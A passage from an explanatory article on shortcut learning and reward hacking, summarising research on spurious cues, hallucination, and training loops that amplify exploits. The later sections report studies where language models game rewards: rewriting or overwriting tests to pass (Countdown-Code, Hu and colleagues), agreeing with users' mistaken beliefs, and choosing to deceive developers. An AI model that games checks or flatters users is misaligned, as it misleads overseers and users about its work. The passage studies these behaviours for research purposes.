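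These clues probably help even a perfect reader. The label records which instruction the worker was following, so when two sentences are ambiguous, the worker's style is extra evidence of the label. More sentences from the same workers would contain the same habits. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't remove such clues either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's second sentences alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

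Gururangan and colleagues point out that no single example is incorrect; the problem is the mix of examples. They warn against just deleting the easy ones. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly with the other two labels and becomes a new clue. They suggest balancing the clues across labels instead. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected examples that people wrote to defeat existing models, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence did poorly on them. But in the later rounds, a model that saw both sentences did little better, so those low scores partly reflect how hard the examples were.

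A stronger learner doesn't help when the shortcut is the better predictor. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models relied even more on a misleading feature when it carried more signal than the intended features.

### When the data do not choose

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance.

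Here several functions share the lowest population loss, so $\Delta$ has no single value. It is zero if the learner uses shape and large if it uses location. The labels fit both the intended task and the location shortcut, much as a network could work out an image patch's position from either objects or colour fringes. The learner's design determines which function it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have learned the location shortcut.

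D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in realistic systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and these differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Language models that differed only in their seeds varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

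D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a shortcut improved the best prediction, identically trained models should all show the same defect. Variation between copies is therefore good evidence that the training data allowed more than one solution. But all 50 image classifiers lost roughly 56 points on pixelated images, and differences between seeds can't explain a loss that every copy shares. Comparing copies can also fail to show that the data allowed other solutions. If every copy of the star-and-moon network relied on location, the copies would agree with one another and all be wrong.

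More data from the same source helps only if it contains examples where the intended rule and the shortcut disagree. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a star where a moon would normally be. A training set of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 10,000 will contain about ten. The intended rule fits the larger set slightly better than the shortcut does, but that doesn't guarantee training will find it.

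### When the learner prefers the easier rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020) built artificial data to see what networks do when an easy cue is less accurate than a hard one. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one number predicted the class correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range, so a network needed several cut-offs to use it.

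Networks of six sizes all scored between 94% and 95% on new examples. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the easy number, but scrambling the other 49 made no difference. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they had memorized most of the exceptions to the easy rule. When the researchers removed the easy number and trained again with the same amount of data, the networks reached 100%, so they were capable of learning the better rule. An extensive search over training settings didn't help, and averaging several networks didn't make them use the harder numbers.

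One explanation for shortcut learning is that cross-entropy updates shrink as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. Once an easy cue lets the model give the label a probability of 0.95, the update for that example is only a twentieth of its maximum size, which leaves little pressure to learn a second cue. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point and add that gradient descent tends to find simple functions.

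In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the intended cue, always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it about 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The remaining 298 were noise. The model fitted every training example, but when they reversed the shortcut so that it matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, even though the intended cue still always matched the label.

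The size of the shortcut matters because a weight of 0.1 on it moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the perfect cue. When a linear model can fit every example, gradient descent on the log loss tends towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares that put each example on the right side of the decision boundary by a fixed margin. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds 0.01 to that sum, compared with 1 for the equivalent weight on the perfect cue. The shortcut is wrong on about 100 training examples, and the model fits those by combining the noise.

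Here the model keeps relying on the shortcut because it can overfit. Puli and colleagues' proof requires many noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions. With far more examples and the same 300 numbers, the model could no longer use noise to fit all the exceptions, so it would have to use the perfect cue. More data can therefore help here, unlike in the cows and camels example.

Changing the loss can also help. Puli and colleagues designed losses that rise again once an example is correctly classified by more than a set margin. A model that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut is right than on the exceptions, so pushing all margins towards the same value favours the perfect cue. On several image and language tasks, these losses reduced reliance on shortcuts without anyone having to identify the shortcuts in the training data.

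### Shortcuts in chatbots

Fine-tuning data for chatbots come from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. For *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues built a program that searches for prompts where a model uses a normal behaviour in the wrong place. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers examined 75 prompts from the search for each model and behaviour. Haiku 4.5 made unwarranted contradictions on 52% of its prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. Because the program searched for failures, these figures don't show how often users would meet them.

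The researchers could trace causes in Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, because its training data are public. About 250 training questions asked when someone invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the right response was to reject the claim. A model could fit these examples equally well by rejecting false claims or by rejecting every question in this form. Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about real inventions. Either change made the models reject fewer true claims, and they still rejected over 90% of false ones.

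Another of Tülu 3's habits came from a shortcut that improved prediction. In one mathematics collection, 23% of the questions used LaTeX, a typesetting notation, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections. About 65% of that collection's answers used a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model used the package 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the results it made up were often wrong. A perfect imitator of the training data would do the same, because LaTeX does help predict the style of the answer. The habit persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checked answers.

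### Has training rewarded the shortcut?

Several writers treat shortcut learning and reward hacking as closely related. Geirhos and colleagues describe reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused *Tetris* to avoid losing. Deng and Yang (2024) use "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where training data reinforce misleading features. Gururangan and colleagues write of models "gaming the benchmark". The example of the cows and camels gives this view some support. Using the background cuts the training loss from 0.325 to 0.119, and gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so training favours a rule that the designers don't want.

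But the background does predict the training labels, and the loss measures this correctly. The designers made their mistake in choosing which photographs to collect, so learning the background is no more exploitation than learning the hospital's cost label was.

The comparison also explains only shortcuts that improve prediction. Location and shape gave the star-and-moon network the same loss, so the loss did not favour location. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained would have scored about five points higher on new examples if they had used the harder rule. If the networks had been exploiting an error in the score, the shortcut should have scored better than the intended rule.

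For a model learning from fixed labels, the four tests give these answers:

| | Shortcut improves prediction | Data do not choose | Learner prefers the easier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a perfect learner fail? | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Would more data from the same source help? | No | Only if it includes cases where the rules disagree | Sometimes |
| Tried, scored and kept? | No | No | No |
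| Can the output change the score without matching a label? | No | No | No |

A shortcut that improves prediction belongs in the wrong-target category. If the data fit the shortcut and the intended rule equally well, the target is incomplete, and whether the model fails depends on the learner. If the learner adopts an easier rule even though another would predict better, the target is correct and the training signal hasn't been exploited, so that case belongs to neither category.

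Researchers make a similar distinction in reinforcement learning. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe systems that stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, even though the training reward was correct. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from specification gaming, although Krakovna had earlier helped to define specification gaming very broadly.

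Shortcuts can involve exploitation when a model learns from scored outputs. One case is the mushroom classifier that relied on the alternating order of its examples. According to the list *Specification Gaming Examples*, its networks were evolved, meaning that a program tried many networks and kept those that scored well. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned through reinforcement learning to run searches on mathematics problems whenever the prompt contained a superficial cue. The habit was clear when the cue matched the type of task in at least 80% of training examples, and it largely vanished at 70% or below. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary almost eliminated it without reducing accuracy. The original reward presumably gave full credit to answers that came with a needless search, so both the correlation in the data and a gap in the scoring contributed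 to the habit.

Shortcut learning is easiest to confuse with exploitation of a training signal when a model that has learned a shortcut provides the reward for training another model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "shortcut learning" as names for the same behaviour, in which a reward model gives high scores for features such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) more precisely says that reward hacking often stems from misleading correlations in human preference data. A reward model that learns from fixed labels to score length has learned a shortcut. Exploitation begins only when training reinforces a language model's padded answers because they score well.

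*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case that involved both steps. Researchers trained a classifier to tell images of a finished task from images of an unfinished one, and used its estimated probability of success as a robot's reward. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, but it learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the classifier's output to 1.0 without completing the task. The classifier's training data contained no failures of that sort, and its error on them mattered only once the robot could produce them.

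## Where do flaws in pretraining data belong?

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, a perfect learner would match the probabilities in that text exactly. Developers want something else, such as true answers or sensible decisions, so flaws in the text can make it a wrong target. However, some well-known failures of language models would disappear if the models learned their text perfectly, so a wrong target doesn't explain those failures.

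### Falsehoods that people often write

If enough people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text well should write it too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods. It tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

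Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The researchers' choice of questions could explain part of this, since they dropped many that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But a second family, which played no part in that choice, showed the same trend. Larger models did better when the researchers turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. The scoring counted "no comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version where they couldn't abstain.

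These results come from models from 2021 or earlier, most of which were trained only to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A perfect predictor would still repeat falsehoods from its training data, but how often would depend on the prompt. Suppose 70% of answers on web forums repeat a superstition about bad luck, but only 5% of encyclopedia articles present it as fact. A perfect predictor would assign the superstition a probability of 70% after a prompt that looks like a forum and 5% after one that looks like an encyclopedia. Prompts changed how truthful GPT-3 was, but they made little difference to the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was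 21% for the best model.

More text from the same forums would contain the same superstitions, so this flaw is target misspecification. It resembles the case of labellers who err in one direction.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models also invent facts that nobody wrote, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. Their argument connects writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them.

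Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Build a test in which half the items come from the error-free training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random. Then use the language model as a classifier, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the chance that the model generates an error satisfies

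$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability they have in the training distribution.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both imply that the model generates errors. If it accepts a tenth of all the false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so it must produce false statements more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts 30% of its own probability on rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so when errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that 30% must fall on errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements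 and errors each make up half the test.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can recognize the right date for a person whose birthday it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday statements appear once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which for 100 million training statements lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18%, with 99% probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of the argument that did not account for prompts or for answers of "I don't know".

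A perfect predictor would make none of these errors, because the text it matches contains none. They come from having too little data about each fact, so they belong with sampling error, not with wrong targets or exploitation.

However, the target influences what a model does when it lacks a fact. Suppose 90% of the passages that discuss someone's birthday give a date. A model that doesn't know the date gets the lowest expected loss by spreading 90% of its probability over the 365 possible dates, about 0.25% each, so it usually names a wrong one. Designers would rather it said it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that does this is easy to build, for instance by giving it a list of known answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

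### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that invented facts survive post-training because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. They suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is one point, so the same guess scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average.

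This second argument concerns an exploitable gap. A confident guess scores higher on the benchmarks than an admission of ignorance, although designers would often prefer the admission. If developers repeatedly keep whichever version of a model scores best, they reinforce guessing. The pretraining argument involves no such selection, and changing the benchmarks would not add the birthdays missing from the training data.

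### Copied text

Websites copy one another, so the same passage can appear thousands of times in a training set. The experiments on repeated documents found that this raises the loss on new text. Copying also changes what the model should predict. Suppose 100 pages begin with the same phrase and each continues differently. If other sites then copy one of those pages 900 times, 901 of the 1,000 pages continue the phrase the same way. A perfect predictor gives that continuation a 90% chance, up from 1%. A few tokens later, the context fits only the copied passage, so every further token has a probability near 1 and the model reproduces the passage word for word.

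Copying also affects which passages an imperfect model memorizes. Suppose memorizing a 100-token passage reduces the loss by 3 units per token. Over the whole training set, the reduction is 300 units if the passage appears once and 300,000 if it appears 1,000 times, so a model that can store only some passages gets the lowest training loss by storing the copied ones.

As with the unevenly repeated documents, this extra weight makes the target wrong if the designers wanted to model how people write, and removing the copies would correct it. Memorizing a passage that appears only once is ordinary overfitting. Some recitation is welcome, as with a famous poem. Repetition also helps models learn facts such as Einstein's birthday, which they seldom get wrong. Removing copied pages needn't undo this, because many people have written about Einstein independently.

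### When the previous token gives the answer away

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something different, a method called teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task where teacher forcing causes problems.

In one example graph, two arms lead from the start node, 5: 5→12→8→3 and 5→7→20→9. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start, 5, and the goal, 3, and has to write the path 5, 12, 8, 3. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 8 leads to 3, only 12 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 12.

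But when the model predicts 8 during training, it is given the correct previous node, 12. Only one link leaves 12, so the model can look up that link and copy the node at its other end. This works for every node except the first one after the start, where the model must choose between 12 and 7.

The lookup rule is an unusual shortcut because it gives correct answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it does harm by using up the training signal. Once a model has learned the rule, only the first node still helps it learn to search backwards. If the model had to choose the right operation out of ten for each of three backward steps, it would face 1,000 combinations. An error in any step would usually make the final answer wrong, and a partly correct search would not lower the loss.

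In the experiments, models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. Training on the path written in reverse greatly improved the results. Hiding the correct previous nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs.

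With two arms, guessing the first node gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while a perfect predictor's loss would be zero. The target is therefore right, and the loss does not reward guessing. The failure is neither a wrong target nor an exploited signal, and is closest to the shortcuts that arise when a model learns an easier rule instead. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimization, since it persists with plenty of data.

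Later work disputes how much the task reveals about next-token prediction. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) made small versions of it learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. One method replaced some of the correct previous nodes with random ones. Another mixed arms of different lengths, and a third sometimes named a node partway along the arm as the goal. The last two leave the lookup rule available, so the rule can't be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund suggests that models need practice on shorter versions of the backward search. But none of the methods worked well on larger graphs.

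In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting just one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They also tried trees that branch at every step, where the shortcut of looking up the next link doesn't work. Ordinary training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must do more than block the shortcut. However, multi-token prediction failed on some star-shaped graphs in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), while a method that trains the model to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all of them.

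Changing the data alone can also be enough. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted hints about later nodes into the training examples, and the models solved longer paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same problem would affect tasks such as writing stories, where an author may have to decide the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first. They did not test this. Frydenlund argues that a failure so easy to remove in small cases is unlikely to matter as much in complex ones.

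### Grammar tied to subject matter

Questions about geography often have the same grammatical form, so a model might learn to respond to the form instead of the meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model answering "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern.

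To study this, the researchers built 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts and gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned pretrained OLMo-2 models on them. The 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly 94% of the time with the usual pattern for that type of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered accuracy only to 93%, but putting the same facts into a pattern from another subject lowered it to 40%. Accuracy was only 13% on nonsense sentences like the one about Paris.

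The fall to 40% is large, but the experiment's design makes the grammatical pattern unusually important. The researchers used neutral wording, like "Paris has an established relationship with", so that the words wouldn't reveal the subject. This left the grammar as one of the few clues to what kind of answer the sentence called for, so even a perfect learner would use it.

The researchers also tested finished models on existing instruction data. When they reworded sentiment questions with synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% on familiar patterns and 48% on others, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. "Familiar" meant patterns in which the model had already answered questions correctly, so some of the difference was built into the comparison. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data.

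This evidence all comes from fine-tuning, but the same mechanism could operate in pretraining, and how to classify it would depend on the text. Where grammar adds information about the next word, a perfect predictor uses it, so the target is wrong for anyone who wants the model to rely on meaning. Where grammar and meaning always lead to the same answer, the text doesn't determine which one a model learns. Nonsense questions probably fall into this second group because they are so rare in ordinary writing.

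### Documents about cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would cheat more after training on text saying that models like it cheat. They generated two sets of documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude always exploits flaws in its reward and one in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it, and the models were trained to predict the text, as in pretraining.

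The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. The largest model in one series cheated on 4.7% of these tasks before the extra training, 9.1% after training on the documents about cheating, and 3.5% after training on the documents about the opposite. For a separate model, Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one of the larger models did not cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and the smallest did not cheat less after training on the opposite.

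More blatant cheating stayed rare. After further training on answer formats, the Haiku model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained without them. Realistic post-training removed this difference, although weaker effects on other behaviour sometimes remained. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used far more text about cheating than training data would normally contain.

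Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a similar idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They asked the models to choose between two actions in situations where an AI might, for example, deceive its developers. They had built the extra documents around questions drawn from articles, and kept a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, separate. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

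| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples changed answers to both sets of questions, but the bad ones changed only answers to the questions they were based on. After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. These results support the idea that pretraining text has a general influence on a model's behavior, but they don't show that stories about misbehaving AI reliably make a model misaligned.

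Neither experiment rewarded misbehaviour while the models learned from the documents, so the changes did not come from exploiting a score. A model that has learned that AI assistants cheat will predict cheating when it has to write the assistant's part. This is the same kind of wrong target as the superstition about mirrors, except that the imitated text describes the model itself. Training with rewards can still build on what a model has read. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, all the models trained in a setting that rewarded cheating, and those that had already read about cheating reasoned more about reward afterwards than the others did.

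### Predicting text and acting well

Even if the data had no flaws, predicting what a skilled person does would differ from doing it well. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which a perfect predictor can still be a poor decision maker.

One flaw arises when the people in the data had information the model lacks. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a stock will rise, and buys or sells accordingly. The records show the trader's profitable purchases and sales, but not what the trader knew. A model that matches these records perfectly will buy or sell at random, predict a profit either way, and lose money half the time. A language model can make a similar mistake when it guesses the author of a paper and then treats its own guess as evidence. As with the pneumonia patients, the records are accurate but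 come from the wrong situation, because in them every purchase was a sign that the stock would rise.

The other problem concerns the model's own future choices. In a card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and someone then asks it to play like a winner. Among the random players,

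$$P(\text{diamond first, win}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18 \qquad\qquad P(\text{heart first, win}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, and the model does too. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would go on to choose two more and win every time, because all winners who started that way did. It avoids the best opening because the players it learned from usually wasted it.

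Both are cases of target misspecification, and neither a larger model nor more records would help. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games solves the card problem. The odds of starting with a diamond double each round, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

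They also retrained a model that had learned to open a padlock from experts who knew the code. A measure of the model's false confidence in its guesses fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

This kind of retraining requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. In a card game, success can be checked against the rules without error. If a fallible grader judges the attempts instead, the model also learns from failures that the grader mistakes for successes.

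## What changes when a score selects the training data?

Retraining a model on its own successful attempts, as Douglas and colleagues did with the card game, is a common way to improve language models. It is also called expert iteration, filtered self-training or rejection sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers use it very widely but seldom document it. The loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the parameter updates alone look like supervised learning. Whether training can exploit a score depends on where the examples come from as well as on the update rule.

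### A search made of supervised steps

In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a scorer, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, rates them. The developers keep the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that scores above a threshold. They then fine-tune the model on the kept answers, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

The fine-tuning step is ordinary supervised learning. The score doesn't appear in the loss, and each update moves the model towards a fixed piece of text. But the model wrote that text, which is in the training set only because it scored well. The loop as a whole therefore searches for high-scoring text and makes the model more likely to produce it.

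*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that one can regard human demonstrations as selected too, by the people who chose them. That selection, however, happens once and doesn't respond to the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and comes from a fixed source independent of the model. The model can't raise this implicit reward, but it can raise its score in a loop where the score selects the training data.

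Take the earlier toy model, in which honest answers are worth 0.8 and score 0.8, while one answer in 1,000 is an exploit worth 0.1 that scores 1.0. Suppose the developers keep the best of four answers to each prompt, and the model then matches the kept answers perfectly. A kept answer is honest only if all four were honest, so the exploit's share $e$ changes as

$$e_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - e_t)^4$$

| Rounds completed | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true value |
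|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.801 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.803 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 22.6% | 0.845 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 64.1% | 0.928 | 0.351 |
| 6 | 98.3% | 0.997 | 0.112 |

Five rounds of picking the best of four answers have the same effect as picking the best of 1,024 once, because $4^5 = 1{,}024$, but they need only 20 answers per prompt. A developer who checked the model after two rounds would see almost nothing wrong.

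Suppose people wrote a fixed set of demonstrations, and one in 1,000 was an exploit. A perfect learner would produce exploits 0.1% of the time. Further passes over the same demonstrations would not change that share, however highly a scorer rated the exploits.

Selection doesn't have to be this strict. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people choose among generated pictures and the chosen ones become training data. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures per request, and a public dataset collects the ones that users pick to enlarge. In the paper's model, the chance of picking an output $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is its reward. With many candidates to choose from, each round changes the output's share to

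$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The odds of an exploit that scores 0.2 more than an honest answer then grow by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ each round. At that rate, the exploit goes from one answer in 1,000 to more than half in 35 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that $t$ rounds of this purely supervised training produce exactly the distribution that reinforcement learning would produce with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$ for moving away from the starting model. They also prove that the loop converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could already produce. In their experiments with small photographs, the loop amplified the reward model's biases.

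Adding fixed data to each round can keep the exploit rare. In the toy example, if a fraction $s$ of the training data is selected answers and the rest is the original demonstrations, a rare exploit's share is multiplied by roughly $4s$ per round. The share levels off at about 0.4% when $s$ is 20%, but climbs to about 46% when $s$ is 50%.

Some recent systems restart training from an earlier model in each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, returns to the same base model and adds the new data to the old. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) likewise retrains from a clean checkpoint, on answers filtered by the same reward used in its reinforcement learning. Restarting discards changes to the parameters, but an exploit can still carry over in the data.

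When a scorer only passes or fails answers, an exploit can't outscore a correct one. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) shows that the accepted answers to a question follow the model's distribution with the failures removed. If the toy model solves a question half the time, removing its failures only raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to 0.2%, and further rounds on that question don't raise it again if the model learns the accepted distribution perfectly. But if the model solves a question honestly only once in 1,000 attempts, half of the accepted answers are exploits. The maths checker's accepted answers were likewise more often wrong on hard problems.

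### Early experiments with GPT-3.5

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues ran 15 rounds of expert iteration on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024). The model wrote five answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. The scores rewarded behavior such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. On four sets of tasks that the model had not trained on, the rate of cheating rose 2.6-fold on average. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point on sorting emails to 19 points on choosing between two programs, one of which only listed the answers to the tests.

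The model's written reasoning also referred more often to what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. Such reasoning helps raise many different flawed scores, which may be why the cheating spread.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on high-scoring answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to seek approval. Across versions of this experiment, some of which put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, cheating on new tasks was 1.3 to 2 times as common as in the better of two baselines. So cheating spread to new tasks whether the model found the high-scoring answers itself or copied them from another model. In both kinds of experiment, at least half the training prompts had a flaw to exploit, far more than in normal training, and the cheats were easy multiple-choice options.

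Training a model on its own high-scoring outputs can only reinforce behavior it already produces, but a better search can widen the range of that behavior. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) let GPT-4o-mini reflect on earlier attempts before trying again, then trained it on the high-scoring results through expert iteration. This may have made the model more likely to learn exploits than standard expert iteration did.

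### Countdown-Code

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a programming task. A model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with a test program, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by finding a correct expression, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer that earns only the proxy reward is a cheat, so the researchers could count cheats exactly.

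To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers first fine-tuned them on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, out of about 16,000. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or nearly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but when it couldn't find an expression, it sometimes changed the test.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, started with almost no cheating but learned to exploit the test within 100 steps. They cheated over 96% of the time in the final evaluation, and their true performance fell. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

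The most convincing evidence that the 1.2% mattered is that cheating stayed near zero when the researchers deleted those cheats from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model ended up solving about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition they tried.

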